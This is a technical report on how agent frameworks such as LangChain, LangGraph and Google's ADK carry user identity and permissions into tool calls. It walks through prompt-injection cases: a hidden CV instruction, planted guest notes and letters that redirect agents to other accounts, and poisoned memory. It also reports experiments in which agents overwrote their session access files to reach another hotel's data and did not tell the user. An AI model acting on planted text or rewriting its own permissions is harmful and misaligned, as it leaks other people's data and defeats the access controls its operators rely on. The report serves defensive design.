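# User identity and permissions in the state of AI agent frameworks

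## How user identity reaches a tool call

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The software does this by calling tools, which are functions that do things like search a database, send an email or issue a refund. Developers often build agents on a framework, a code library that passes messages to the model, runs the tools and keeps track of the conversation.

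A shop that offers an agent to its customers runs the same code for all of them, and the agent's tools can usually reach everyone's records. So each tool call depends on who the current customer is and what that customer may do. Security people distinguish authentication, which establishes who someone is, for instance by checking a password, from authorization, which decides whether that person may perform a given action. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, warn that people often confuse the two. A valid login credential proves that a request comes from a known party, but not that the party may make that request.

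### One run, step by step

Suppose a customer, Ana, logs in to the shop's website. The host application, meaning the program that runs the agent, checks her password and looks up her user ID, 4817. When she types "Where is my last order?", the host application starts a run. It passes her message to the model and puts her user ID in the run context, a set of data for tools to read.

The framework sends the model Ana's message and a tool schema for each tool, which gives the tool's name, description, and arguments. The model can respond with a tool call, a structured request containing a tool name and argument values. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide lists five steps: the application sends a request with the available tools, receives a tool call, executes the matching code, sends the output back, and receives either a final answer or more tool calls. Anthropic's *How tool use works* likewise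 states that "the model never runs anything on its own."

In Ana's case, the model calls `find_orders` with `limit` set to 1. `limit` is a model argument, because the model chose its value. The function also needs a `user_id`, an injected argument that the framework leaves out of the tool schema and fills from the run context. The tool then queries the database for customer 4817's latest order, the framework adds the result to the conversation, and the model writes Ana a reply.

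OpenAI's guide recommends the same arrangement as a way to take work off the model. If the application already has an order ID from an earlier menu, the developer should offer the model a `submit_refund()` tool with no arguments and let code supply the ID. This matters more with a user ID, because whoever supplies it determines whose records the tool opens.

If the application fails to restrict a user's access, the database may not restrict it either. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, studied a hotel-management service run by their own organization. Its database account can read every row of every table, so only a filter in the application code separates one hotel's guest data from another's. The service opens a new database connection for each request, because a reused connection could still carry the previous user's access, and the resulting leak would leave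 no trace in the log. This added about 638 milliseconds per request on the network path they measured, compared with 30 for a typical query.

### Where the user ID can sit

Ana's ID was stored in the run context. A developer could have put it in several other places, which differ mainly in who can write to them.

| Place | What it is | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text the model reads | The host application, the user, tool code through its results, and the author of any document the agent reads |
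| Model argument | A value in a tool call | The model, and indirectly anyone whose text the model reads |
| Run context | Data passed in at the start for tools to read | The host application; in some frameworks also tool code during the run |
| Agent state | The working data of a conversation, including messages and custom fields | The host application, framework code and tool code; the model or a document's author if a tool copies their text into a field |
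| Store | Data kept across conversations, looked up by a key such as a user ID | The host application and tool code in any session; the model or a document's author if the agent saves their text |
| Signed token | A record with a cryptographic signature, which an outside service checks | Only the login service that holds the signing key |

The prompt is the weakest of these places to put the user's identity. A host application can write "the current user is 4817" at the top, but the model reads that line in the same stream as everything that follows. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this to make the model follow their instructions, either by typing them in or by planting them in something the agent will read. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's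 system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. Current models don't enforce a boundary between the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's data within the prompt.

An argument supplied by the model has the same weakness, even when the tool checks the value. Baig and colleagues tested this with agents from five model providers. The logged-in user had access to three hotels and was working in one. In one version of the tool, the model supplied a hotel ID and the server checked that the user had access to that hotel. The user then made a routine request for another hotel's figures to make a comparison. The agent requested the other hotel's data in 26 of 41 trials, and the tool returned it every time because the user had access to that hotel too.

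Those 26 cases count as leaks only under the rule that a session should stay within one hotel, since the user asked for the comparison and had the right to see it. The trials show that enforcement of that rule depended on the model. Three GPT-5.6 models declined in all 15 of their trials, while the other models requested the data in all 26 of theirs. When the researchers added a standing instruction never to fetch another hotel's data, there were no leaks in 33 trials, though they ran those only on Claude and GPT-5.6 models. Removing the hotel ID from the tool schema made it impossible for any model to name another hotel in a call through the tool.

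Run context avoids the problem as long as nothing can change it after the run begins. Agent state is harder to protect because it is meant to change. If a tool takes a user ID from a model argument and saves it in a state field, later tools will read that field as though the host application had written it. Many frameworks also save copies of agent state, called checkpoints, so that a run can resume from them. Anyone who can edit a checkpoint can change the user identity stored in it.

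A memory store uses the user ID as its lookup key, so a wrong key opens someone else's data. The stored contents are also a risk, because text from an untrusted document can enter memory in one session and reappear in another looking like the agent's own notes. Surapani and colleagues cite work by Patlan and colleagues showing that agents can be more vulnerable to planted memories than to direct injection.

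A signed token is the only entry in the table that an outside service can check for itself. If anyone alters the user ID inside it, the signature no longer matches. Baig and colleagues sent their deployed server seven kinds of bad request, including an unsigned token, a token with extra access written in after signing, and an identity given only in a request header. The server refused all seven. (They did not test whether it accepts a good token.)

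However, a signature does not stop someone from presenting another person's token. A similar problem occurred in the hotel experiment, which ran on a separate test server that kept each session's access data in a plain file instead of a signed token. Some agents used a session file from a neighbouring trial, and the log attributed their actions to the file's owner.

### Prompt injection as a way round authorization

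The underlying problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the billing records.

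Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using that authority for a person who lacks it. The compiler had authority from its user and from its own licence, and it had no way to specify which to use for a given write. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A user without permission to write to the billing file would have had no capability for that file to give the compiler.

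A user ID in a model argument is much like the file name in Hardy's compiler story: it identifies someone's records but doesn't prove the right to open them. A signed token is closer to a capability because it carries the user's name with evidence from the login service. Hardy could repair his compiler, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" and that developers should use ordinary code to limit what the system can do, since filters will not catch every rewording of an attack.

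Surapani and colleagues base their account of prompt injection on the same idea. An agent needs permission to read an email inbox, and strangers can use that inbox to put text in front of the model. The agent's permission to read a message does not give the sender permission to issue orders. If the agent obeys the message anyway, the sender uses the user's authority without logging in.

In their worked example, a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent without passing on the restriction that the task was read-only. The finance agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential. The payment service authenticates the caller correctly but has no way to find out that the request began with a stranger's email.

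On this view, the harm depends much more on what the agent can access when it obeys an attack than on how the attack is worded. A detector that misses a few percent of attacks may be good enough for a chatbot, but if an agent can make payments, an attacker can keep trying until one goes through. Surapani and colleagues therefore propose that an agent that has read untrusted content should need fresh authorization before it writes anything. David C reports a simpler rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing a party's text should have only that party's privileges.

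Both rules interfere with the jobs people want agents to do. An assistant that pays invoices has to act on what the invoices contain, and asking the user to confirm each payment can also fail as a safeguard. Surapani and colleagues themselves warn that people who see too many confirmation requests start approving them mechanically.

It is also hard to say how often such attacks succeed outside the laboratory. In August 2026, the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) ranked prompt injection as the top risk for language-model applications for the third year running. OWASP (2026) says the new edition draws on research from thousands of real AI security incidents, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that relatively few recorded incidents involved prompt injection. The ranking seems to reflect practitioners'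 judgment more than a count of attacks.

### Three different failures

**The identity is wrong from the start.** The host application may attach a session to the wrong account, or accept a user ID that the caller typed into a request. Even a very small mistake can make every later step run correctly for the wrong person. Baig and colleagues found during development that their code for reading hotel numbers out of access groups accepted digits from any script, so a group name written with Arabic-Indic digits gave access to the same hotel as its ordinary spelling. An administrator would have taken the two names for different groups. Protections around the model don't help here, because the error happens before the model does anything.

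**The identity changes during the run.** The host application sets the correct identity, and then a tool, the model or an attacker overwrites it. This happened in the hotel experiment without anyone asking for it. After the researchers removed the hotel ID from the tool, the session's access was still stored in an ordinary file, and some agents could run shell commands. In 12 of 56 trials, the agent changed that access and got the other hotel's data. Seven agents overwrote the file they had been issued and five wrote a new one. None of them told the user. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 11 of these cases and GPT-5.4-mini for one, while Claude Opus 5 never did it, with or without a shell. Protecting the user ID therefore requires both hiding it from the tool schema and giving the agent no other way to write to the place where it is stored.

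**A tool call can carry the right user's identity even when the user did not ask for the action.** *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes this problem: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." In the hotel experiment, the researchers planted instructions in a guest note that the tool returned with a reservation. When the tool schema still included the hotel ID, Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the note and fetched another hotel's data in 9 of 18 trials. No other model did. The user's identity was correct throughout, and the user had access to both hotels. Removing the hotel ID from the schema stops the model from choosing another hotel, but an agent that may cancel bookings in the right hotel can still cancel the wrong booking.

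Dantuluri and Sundi, who work for a company that sells access controls for agents, propose designing systems so that an agent cannot exceed the authority someone explicitly gave it, even if an attacker fully controls its output. The narrower that authority is, the better this protects against unwanted actions. A permission such as "may send email" doesn't specify the recipient or the purpose. Per-call authorization is narrower because code outside the model checks, before a tool runs, whether that call is allowed with those argument values.

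Deciding where to put that check is difficult. Surapani and colleagues observe that a check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass, while a check at the database or payment service is hard to bypass but often has only the caller's credential to go on. If planted text leads the agent to cancel Ana's order, the database receives a valid request from customer 4817 to cancel customer 4817's own order.

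## LangChain and LangGraph: fixed context, writable state and long-term store

LangChain is an open-source framework for building agents. The company behind it also maintains LangGraph, a lower-level library that runs an agent step by step and saves its progress. According to LangChain's *Runtime*, an agent built with the `create_agent` function runs on LangGraph, so the two handle user identity in the same way.

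A LangChain tool gets the current user's identity through a parameter named `runtime`. If a developer adds this parameter to a tool function with the type `ToolRuntime`, the framework fills it in when the tool runs and leaves it out of the tool schema. In an example from LangChain's *Tools*, the function `get_user_preference` has the parameters `pref_name` and `runtime`, but the model sees only `pref_name`.

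The `ToolRuntime` object gives the tool access to the run context, the agent state and the store, along with details such as the conversation ID. On Agent Server, LangChain's software for hosting agents, the object also provides server information, which can include the authenticated user. LangChain reserves the name `runtime`, so using it for an ordinary tool argument causes an error.

LangGraph's `ToolNode` fills in `runtime` when it executes the model's tool calls. This doesn't happen if developers call the tool directly from their own execution code. According to a forum reply to yury in *How to pass runtime to dynamically bind tools?*, the call then fails because `runtime` is a required field. This is a good outcome because the tool stops with an error instead of running without a user.

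Older LangChain code often uses `InjectedState` instead, a label that makes the framework fill an argument from agent state after the model has written its tool call. The model doesn't see these arguments either (LangChain, *InjectedState*), but tools can still write to the state that supplies their values.

### Setting the user ID at startup

The developer first declares what the run context contains, and the host application then supplies the values each time it starts a run. For Ana's shop, the code could look like this:

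```python
@dataclass
class ShopContext:
    user_id: str

@tool
def find_orders(limit: int, runtime: ToolRuntime[ShopContext]) -> str:
    """Find the customer's most recent orders."""
    return query_orders(runtime.context.user_id, limit)

agent = create_agent(model, tools=[find_orders],
                     context_schema=ShopContext)

agent.invoke({"messages": [question]},
             context=ShopContext(user_id="4817"))
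```

`ShopContext` is a dataclass, a Python class made of named fields. The `context_schema` argument specifies this class as the context type. After the website logs Ana in, the application passes her ID through the `context` argument of `invoke`. LangChain notes that before LangGraph 0.6, applications passed this information in a general settings dictionary under `config['configurable']`.

That dictionary still carries the thread ID, which identifies the conversation. LangChain advises passing both a thread ID and a context on every call in production. The thread ID selects which saved messages the model reads, and the context determines whose records the tools open. The documented example doesn't link the two. If the host application opened one customer's thread with another customer's context, the model would read the first customer's messages while the tools used the second customer's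 account. The application therefore has to check who owns a thread before resuming it.

The run context doesn't reach the model unless the developer's code copies it into the prompt. When the role in the context is "admin", an example in LangChain's *Context engineering in agents* adds a line to the prompt saying that the user has admin access. This may help the model give sensible answers, but it doesn't restrict what any tool will do.

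### What LangChain puts where

LangChain's documentation divides an agent's data by whether it can change and how long it lasts.

| | Context | State | Store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical contents | User IDs, permissions, API keys, database connections | Messages, uploaded files, authentication status, tool results | User preferences, memories, historical data |
| Lifetime | One run | One conversation, if the application saves checkpoints | Across conversations |
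| How it changes | The host application passes new values with the next run | A tool or other agent code returns an update | Code writes a value under a namespace and key |

Permissions are in the fixed context, while authentication status is in the writable state because a visitor may start chatting anonymously and log in halfway through, and the context cannot change until the next run.

This reasoning can lead to advice to put user identity in state. In the LangChain forum thread *Support passing runtime context in Send API*, codeonym asked for a way to change the context partway through a run, for example to set a new `user_id`. One reply said that context should stay the same for the whole run and that anything that changes belongs in state. codeonym agreed, because several agents can share a run and a change made for one would affect the others. Another reply then recommended putting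 values such as `user_id` in state.

This keeps the agents consistent with each other, but it puts the user ID where a tool can overwrite it. An application can avoid the problem by ending the run when the user logs in and starting another with the new ID in its context. The conversation continues because the thread ID stays the same.

Checkpoints are another reason to keep identity out of state. *LangGraph设计与实现*, a Chinese-language guide to LangGraph's design and source code, explains that LangGraph saves state in checkpoints but does not save context. If the user ID is in context, the host application has to supply it again when a conversation resumes, presumably from a current login. If it is in state, LangGraph restores it as it was saved. The guide also warns that people may export or share checkpoints, so they should not contain API keys. Restoring saved data can also be dangerous.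 In the flaw CVE-2025-68664, LangChain restored saved data as trusted objects.

### Examples that put identity within the model's reach

A LangChain tool changes state by returning a `Command`, an object that lists the fields to update and their new values. In the documented example `set_user_name`, the model supplies `new_name` and the tool returns a `Command` that writes it to the state field `user_name`. Later steps in the run read the new value. This is harmless if the agent uses the name only to greet people, but if a developer copied the function and changed `user_name` to `user_id`, the model could switch accounts.

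The `authenticated` flag in LangChain's documentation has more serious consequences. In one example, middleware (code that runs between the steps of an agent) reads the flag from state and, unless it is true, offers the model only tools whose names begin with `public_`. Another example, `authenticate_user`, sets the flag. The only argument the model supplies is a password, which `authenticate_user` compares with the word "correct" in what LangChain labels a simplified check.

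If a developer built a real login this way, the user would have to type the password into the chat and the model would copy it into a tool call. Both messages are part of agent state, so any saved checkpoints would contain the password. The flag also doesn't record who logged in, and nothing in the example makes it expire. Any other tool that returns a `Command` with `authenticated` set to true would unlock the same tools without a password. ScopeGate and AgentCap, two proposed designs, avoid this by keeping permissions outside agent state.

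The `authenticate_user` example probably wouldn't work as printed. LangChain requires a `Command` to include a message reporting the result of the tool call, and `ToolNode` raises an error if that message is missing, as it is here. Anyone who copied the example would need to add the message first, and that might be a good time to move the password check to the host application.

LangChain also shows how to filter tools by a role stored in the run context, which a tool cannot change with a `Command`. An admin gets every tool, an editor gets all except `delete_data`, and anyone else gets only tools whose names start with `read_`. In one version of this example, a run without a context gets the most restricted set.

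By contrast, a similar filter looks up a user's enabled tools in the store and, if it finds no record, leaves the full list in place, including `export_tool` in the example. That may be reasonable for trying out new features. If a developer reused the code for permissions, a user with no record would get every tool on the list.

All these filters act on the list of tools that LangChain sends to the model. Hiding a tool is different from refusing to run it, so a tool that can do damage should check the user's role again when it runs.

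### User IDs as model arguments

Some of the documented tools get the user ID from the model. In LangChain's main example of long-term memory, `get_user_info` and `save_user_info` both take `user_id` as an argument the model fills in, and use it as the key to the store. In the first session, the user asks the agent to save a record for a person with the ID `abc123`. In the second, someone asks for the user with that ID, and the agent replies with the name, age and email address.

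The example has no login and no run context, so anyone who can talk to this agent and knows or guesses a record's ID can read or overwrite that record. That could be acceptable for a staff tool whose users are allowed to see every record, but it would be a bad starting point for a customer service agent. LangChain's example of a well-described tool, `search_orders`, has the same weakness. It does the same job as `find_orders` in Ana's shop, but the model fills in `user_id`.

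Other examples in the documentation are safer. `get_preference` and `save_preference` take the user ID from the run context, so the model chooses only which preference to read or write. It cannot reach another user's preferences through these tools.

The model can still save bad text under the right user's ID. `save_preference` accepts any preference name and any value. A separate example reads the preference `communication_style` from the same part of the store and inserts it into the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. LangChain doesn't present the two examples as one application, but a developer could easily combine them. A planted document could then get the model to save an instruction as Ana's communication style, and that instruction would appear in the system prompt of her later conversations. The documented code for a user's preferred model avoids this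 by accepting only names from a fixed list.

Putting the user ID in the run context also doesn't restrict access if the tool doesn't use it for that. LangChain's `fetch_user_data` reads a user ID, an API key and a database connection from the context, then runs a query written by the model. It passes the connection and the key to the query, but not the user ID. It uses the ID only in its reply, which gives the number of results "for user" followed by the ID. Unless the key or the connection is itself limited to one user, the query could return anyone's data, and the reply would still show this user's ID.

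### Two accounts and a planted instruction

LangChain's documentation includes a small financial assistant with two accounts. Alice Johnson (`user123`) has a premium account with a balance of $5,000, and Bob Smith (`user456`) has a standard account with $1,200. The following attack on the assistant is hypothetical.

Suppose Alice has logged in and asks the agent to summarize a letter and report her balance. The letter contains a line saying that all account questions should use `user456`, and the model obeys it, as one model did with the planted guest note in the hotel experiment.

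**The ID is in the run context.** LangChain's example works this way. The tool `get_account_info` takes no arguments from the model and reads the user ID from `runtime.context`, so the model can call it but cannot pass in `user456`. The tool looks up `user123` and returns Alice's balance of $5,000. The model might still make a mistake in its answer, such as calling this Bob's balance, but Bob's data never enters the conversation.

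**The ID is in a state field that a tool can write.** Suppose the developer moves the ID to a state field and adds a tool, `set_user_id`, modelled on `set_user_name`. The host application starts the run with `user123` in the field. After reading the letter, the model calls `set_user_id` with `user456`, and the tool returns a `Command` that overwrites the field. At the next step, the model calls `get_account_info`, which reads the field and returns Bob's name and balance of $1,200.

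The schema of `get_account_info` still has no user ID, so a security reviewer who looked only at that tool would find nothing wrong. The mistake also persists after the run if the application has saved a checkpoint and does not reset the field. In LangChain's example, the user goes on to ask "What was my balance again?" in the same thread. Any new lookup would then open Bob's account again.

**The ID is a model argument.** The developer gives `get_account_info` a `user_id` argument, as in LangChain's `get_user_info`. The model calls it with `user456` and reads Bob's $1,200 balance in one step. Alice's correct ID may be in the run context, but it doesn't prevent this if the tool doesn't read it. Alice could also do this without a planted letter, by telling the agent that she is `user456`.

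The developer could fix this third version by having the tool compare the argument with the ID in the context and refuse if they differ. For a customer with one account, though, the argument would then serve no purpose. Storing the user ID in state is also safe from this attack as long as no tool writes to that field, but another developer could later add a tool that does without changing `get_account_info`.

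### How immutable the context is

LangChain describes the run context as immutable, but LangGraph only partly enforces this. LangGraph wraps the context in an object called `Runtime`, whose definition is quoted in the guide to LangGraph's source code. `Runtime` is a frozen dataclass, so Python raises an error if code tries to replace `runtime.context`, or any other field, with a different object.

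Freezing `Runtime` doesn't freeze the context object inside it. In the official reference for the same class, also titled LangChain's *Runtime*, the example context is an ordinary dataclass with a `user_id` field and no `frozen=True`, so Python will accept `runtime.context.user_id = "user456"`. The freeze only stops code from reassigning `Runtime`'s own fields, so it doesn't fully enforce the rule that context stays the same, contrary to the Chinese guide.

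Later tools in the same run would also read `user456` after such a change. LangGraph creates a new `Runtime` for each task, but each one points to the same context object, and LangChain's *ToolRuntime* states that tools share that context. The financial assistant example passes one context object to two runs in a row, so the wrong ID would carry over into the second run. Creating a new object for every request would limit the damage to one run.

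A careless assignment to a field of the context takes effect immediately, but state, which is supposed to be changeable, is stricter about direct edits. A forum reply to J3zus in *How to change create_agent state from middleware during tool execution* says that editing the state object directly does not reliably save a change, and that the code needs to return a `Command`.

Developers can close most of this gap by declaring their own context class with `@dataclass(frozen=True)`. If the class holds permissions, developers should store them in a tuple, which cannot change, because code can still add items to a list inside a frozen object.

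This may not work when a run starts over a network. The context then arrives as a plain dictionary instead of the declared class, according to LangChain's reference page for its command-line agent. Any code can change a dictionary, so a tool that receives one would have to build a frozen object from it or rely on other code not to change it.

LangGraph also lets a subgraph, a smaller agent program that runs as a step inside another, have its own context. The quoted source code uses the subgraph's context if there is one and the parent's otherwise. If the developer passes the wrong user ID in the subgraph's context, the subgraph could therefore have a different user ID from the rest of the agent.

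None of this lets a model change the context by itself. The model would need a tool whose code assigns to the context or runs Python that the model has written. LangChain's documentation includes an example of the second kind, a calculator that passes the model's text to `eval`, which evaluates any Python expression. An attacker who controlled that text could run code in the same process as the agent, where a frozen dataclass offers little protection. Freezing the context helps guard against programming mistakes, but an agent that runs arbitrary code needs to do so in a separate environment without access to the user's identity data.

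### The authenticated user on Agent Server

LangGraph doesn't verify the user ID in the run context, but Agent Server can supply an identity from a login check.

The user logs in with an authentication provider and receives a token, which the user's app sends to Agent Server with each request. The server then runs a function that the developer wrote and marked with `@auth.authenticate`. In the example in LangChain's reference, this function verifies the token and returns the user's identity and permissions, or rejects the request with an "Unauthorized" error. A tool can read the identity as `runtime.server_info.user.identity`.

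Whoever sends the request to start a run on a LangChain server can choose what is in the run context, because the request accepts a `context` object. If Alice's browser talks to the server directly, she could log in as herself and send a context with Bob's ID, `user456`. A tool that reads `runtime.context.user_id` would then open Bob's account, while one that reads `server_info.user.identity` would open hers. Applications that send all requests through their own backend are safer, because the backend can fill in the context after checking the login.

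The same request has an `input` field, which supplies the agent's starting state. A direct caller might therefore be able to set `authenticated` to true without calling `authenticate_user`, unless the developer has blocked that field.

The server's identification of a user is only as reliable as the developer's authentication function. LangChain's example leaves verification to a placeholder called `verify_token`, and a function that accepted any token would return an unverified identity. The permissions the function returns don't automatically restrict tools. The server can apply the developer's access rules to its own resources, but a tool that issues refunds still needs code to check that the user may issue that particular refund.

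LangChain's *ServerInfo* also specifies that the server information is empty when LangGraph runs without LangChain's deployment software. A documented safeguard called `auth_gate` stops a run if there is server information but no authenticated user, so without that software it lets every run through. A company that tested its agent on Agent Server and later moved it to its own web server would lose this protection without seeing an error. LangChain's *custom auth* guide excludes that kind of deployment, so the company's own web application would have to authenticate users and put their IDs in the run context.

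## Google's Agent Development Kit: permissions kept in session state

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) is a framework for building agents in Python, TypeScript, Go, Java and Kotlin. LangChain separates fixed context from writable state, but ADK keeps most of this data in one dictionary called session state. Google's safety examples store a user ID and a permission policy in session state, which tools can write to during a run.

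### How a run starts

ADK stores each conversation as a session. For Ana's shop, the host application would log her in and then create one:

```python
session = await session_service.create_session(
    app_name="shop", user_id="4817", session_id="s1",
    state={"session_user_id": "4817"})
```

The optional `state` argument sets the initial session state. When Ana sends a message, the host application calls `runner.run_async` with her user ID, the session ID and the message. Google's *Agent context* explains that ADK then builds the context objects that the agent's code will read. ADK then runs the agent until it gives a final answer. Google calls this cycle an invocation.

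Ana's ID is now in both the `user_id` field of the session record and the `session_user_id` entry in the state dictionary. State updates can change only the dictionary entry.

The examples in Google's *State* look up a session by app name, user ID and session ID. If the host application combined Ana's user ID with another customer's session ID, the lookup should find nothing. In LangChain's example, the application itself has to check that a thread belongs to the user.

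Session state carries over from one message to the next, so a policy set at the start stays in place until code changes it. If the shop revokes an employee's permission on Tuesday, a session opened on Monday still has the old policy. The host application can correct this by sending a state change with the next message. It can also append an event containing the change, as in Google Cloud's *Manage sessions with Agent Development Kit*.

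### What the key prefixes do

The beginning of a key determines who shares its value and how long ADK keeps it.

| Prefix | Who shares the value | How long it lasts | Google's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One session | As long as the session | `current_intent` |
| `user:` | All of one user's sessions in the app | Across sessions | `user:preferred_language` |
| `app:` | All users of the app | Across sessions | `app:global_discount_code` |
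| `temp:` | All agents and tools in one invocation | Until the final answer | `temp:raw_api_response` |

The first three kinds survive a restart only if the developer chooses a storage service that saves them, such as a database.

A key's prefix determines how widely a bad value spreads. If a tool in Ana's session saved a false role without a prefix, the mistake would affect only that conversation. Under `user:` it would also affect all her later conversations, and under `app:` it would affect every customer. Any tool can write to all four kinds of key, because the prefixes don't restrict write access.

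### Read-only and writable context

ADK gives different context objects to different parts of the program. A function that builds the agent's standing instructions gets a `ReadonlyContext`, and Python raises an error if the function tries to assign a new value to a key. The function can still change a list stored in the context, as with a frozen context in LangChain.

Tools get a `ToolContext`, which can read and write state. Callbacks, which are functions that ADK runs at fixed points such as before a tool call, also get a context object that can do both. In Python and TypeScript, Google has merged the tool and callback versions into a single `Context` class.

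The read-only version therefore doesn't cover the code that a model can trigger. That code can write to any key, so a tool that needs to save a shopping cart gets an object that can also replace the permission policy. ADK records changes made through these objects as events in the session's history, which helps a developer find out afterwards which step changed a value.

Google's example of passing data between tools has the same risk. `get_user_profile` writes an ID to `temp:current_user_id`, and `get_user_orders` fetches the orders for whatever ID it finds there. As with the writable state field in the LangChain attack, the tool schemas give no sign of the problem. (In Google's example the ID is a random number standing in for a real lookup.)

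### A query tool with its policy in state

Google's *Safety and Security for AI Agents* distinguishes a tool's arguments, which the model sets, from the tool context, which the developer can set in ordinary code. The tool can use this context to check what the model has asked for.

The guide's example is a tool that runs database queries. Its policy names two permitted tables, `mytable1` and `mytable2`, and sets `select_only` to true, which limits the tool to reading data. The developer saves this policy in session state under the key `query_tool_policy`. When the model calls the tool with a query, the tool reads the policy and works out which tables the query would use. If any of them is not permitted, the tool returns an error that names the permitted tables. If all of them are permitted, it still refuses any query that doesn't start with `SELECT`, the command for reading data.

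This is per-call authorization, and as long as the policy is intact, the result doesn't depend on why the model wrote the query. Even if a planted document led the model to query the payroll table, the tool would still block it.

The policy restricts which tables the agent can query, but not which rows. If `mytable1` holds every customer's orders, Ana's agent can read all of them, so the shop would also need a filter on her user ID.

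Google describes the code as conceptual, and it would need work before real use. Some databases accept a second command after a semicolon, so a query that begins with `SELECT` could also delete data. The Java version also reverses the read-only test, applying the `SELECT` rule only when `select_only` is false.

### What would have to go wrong for the policy to change

The model can edit the policy only if the developer has built something that lets it or has left session state open to outside callers.

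The simplest case would be a tool designed to change the policy. Suppose a developer adds `request_table_access`, which adds a table to the list when the model gives a reason. Planted text could lead the model to call it, and the query tool would then allow queries on the new table as if the developer had approved it. The two tools don't have to belong to the same agent, because a sub-agent shares its parent's session state.

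A general-purpose tool could also change the policy by accident. Google's `set_user_preference` takes a preference name and a value from the model, then saves the value under `user:` followed by the name. It can't overwrite `query_tool_policy`, because that key has no `user:` prefix. But a developer might rename the key `user:query_tool_policy` so that each user's policy carries over between conversations. The model could then overwrite the policy by setting a "preference" called `query_tool_policy`.

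`set_user_preference` saves text, but the query tool expects a dictionary. In Python, this mismatch would make the tool fail with an error. The Go version ignores the failed conversion, skips both checks and runs the query, so saving any text would remove the limits.

A stored credential is exposed in the same way. In another of Google's examples, a tool logs in to an outside service with an API credential stored under `user:my_api_credential`. The Java version uses whatever value is stored there. A planted instruction could have the model save an attacker's API key as the preference `my_api_credential`, and the tool would then send the user's data to the service under the attacker's account. The two examples appear in the same guide, though Google doesn't present them as one application.

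### Changes from outside the agent

Google's *Use the API Server* describes a web server for testing agents before deployment. The caller puts the user ID in the URL and can send the initial state in the request body. Another kind of request changes the state of an existing session. None of the example requests includes a login.

Anyone who can reach such a server can therefore claim to be customer 4817 or replace the query policy. That is acceptable on a developer's own computer, but a company that puts the server online would need to add a login check and stop callers from choosing the user ID.

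The documentation for assistant-ui, a library for building chat interfaces that can connect to ADK, tells developers to treat state changes from the browser as untrusted. The library's ready-made server route ignores these changes unless the developer supplies code to validate them. The documentation also says the user ID should come from an authenticated request, because a session ID is "an identifier rather than authorization."

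assistant-ui also warns against accepting `app:` or `user:` keys from callers who aren't authorized to change them. A developer who uses Google's two safety examples would have to reject `query_tool_policy` and `session_user_id` as well, although neither has a prefix.

### Blocking a call that names another user

Google's other guardrail is a callback that runs before each tool call and compares the argument `user_id_param` with `session_user_id` in state. If they differ, the callback returns an error and ADK doesn't run the tool. This is useful when the developer can't change the tool.

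If a planted letter led Ana's agent to request customer 5120's orders, the callback would block the call as long as `session_user_id` in state was still Ana's ID. If an earlier tool had changed it to 5120, the callback would allow calls for customer 5120 and block calls for Ana.

A safer version would compare the argument with the user ID that the host application passed to `run_async`. An ordinary state update doesn't change that ID, and Google's Kotlin example for searching memory reads it from `toolContext.userId`.

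The Python callback also mishandles missing values. If the host application did not save `session_user_id` and the tool call has no `user_id_param`, both values are empty, so the callback treats them as equal and allows the call. If the host application did save the ID, the callback blocks every tool that has no `user_id_param`, including harmless ones. The Go version is safer because it blocks the call whenever the state contains no user ID.

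Google points out that a callback may not work if the tool's arguments don't contain the information it needs. A tool that cancels an order might take only an order number, so the callback would have to look up who placed the order.

A callback also covers only the agent it is attached to. For general policies, Google recommends a plugin, which applies to every agent its runner starts. One plugin Google suggests uses a small Gemini model to check whether inputs and outputs are safe. This can catch problems that no rule covers, but it shouldn't replace a simple comparison of user IDs.

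### Model text in state, and state in prompts

ADK can save a model's text in state without using a tool. If the developer sets an `output_key` for an agent, ADK stores the agent's final response under that key. Google's example stores a greeting under `last_greeting`.

This is harmless for a greeting, but suppose one of the shop's agents reads the customer's message and outputs the account number, with `output_key` set to `customer_id`. A second agent's tool then reads `customer_id` from state and opens that account. Ana could reach someone else's account by typing its number. The tool would follow Google's distinction, since it takes the ID from context instead of an argument, but the ID would still have come from the model.

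ADK can also copy state into prompts. If the developer writes `{topic}` in an agent's instructions, ADK replaces it with the value of `topic` in state before sending the instructions to the model. Together with `output_key`, this can put one model's output, including any planted text it repeats, into another agent's instructions. LangChain's `communication_style` preference could do much the same. ADK copies only the keys that the developer names, so a policy or token in state doesn't reach the model this way by default.

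Google makes a stronger statement about CX Agent Studio, its product for building customer-service agents. Google Cloud's *Python code tools* says that "language models cannot directly modify session state" and that only Python tools and callbacks can change it.

In the sample code that follows, the model can change state indirectly by calling the tool `update_customer_loyalty_points`. The tool adds a number chosen by the model to the customer's balance and saves the result in state. The model also decides when to call the tool. The sample sets no upper limit on the number, so a customer who persuaded the agent to add a million points would have them in the profile.

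The sample forbids negative balances, but Pydantic, the library that enforces this, normally checks the value when it loads the profile, not when the code later changes it. If the model subtracted too many points, the tool would save a negative balance and then fail on the next call.

The tool does keep the model away from the customer's other profile fields, such as email address and plan. How much control the model has over state depends on how the developer writes each tool.

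### Fixing the policy when the tool is built

Google's safety guide shows that the developer can instead pass the query policy in when creating the tool, as `QueryTool(policy=policy)`. The tool then keeps its own policy, and changes to session state don't affect it. Google gives this option one line of code before going back to the version that uses state.

The developer should have the tool copy the policy. Otherwise, the tool and the code that created it may share a Python dictionary, and a later change to that dictionary would also change the tool's policy.

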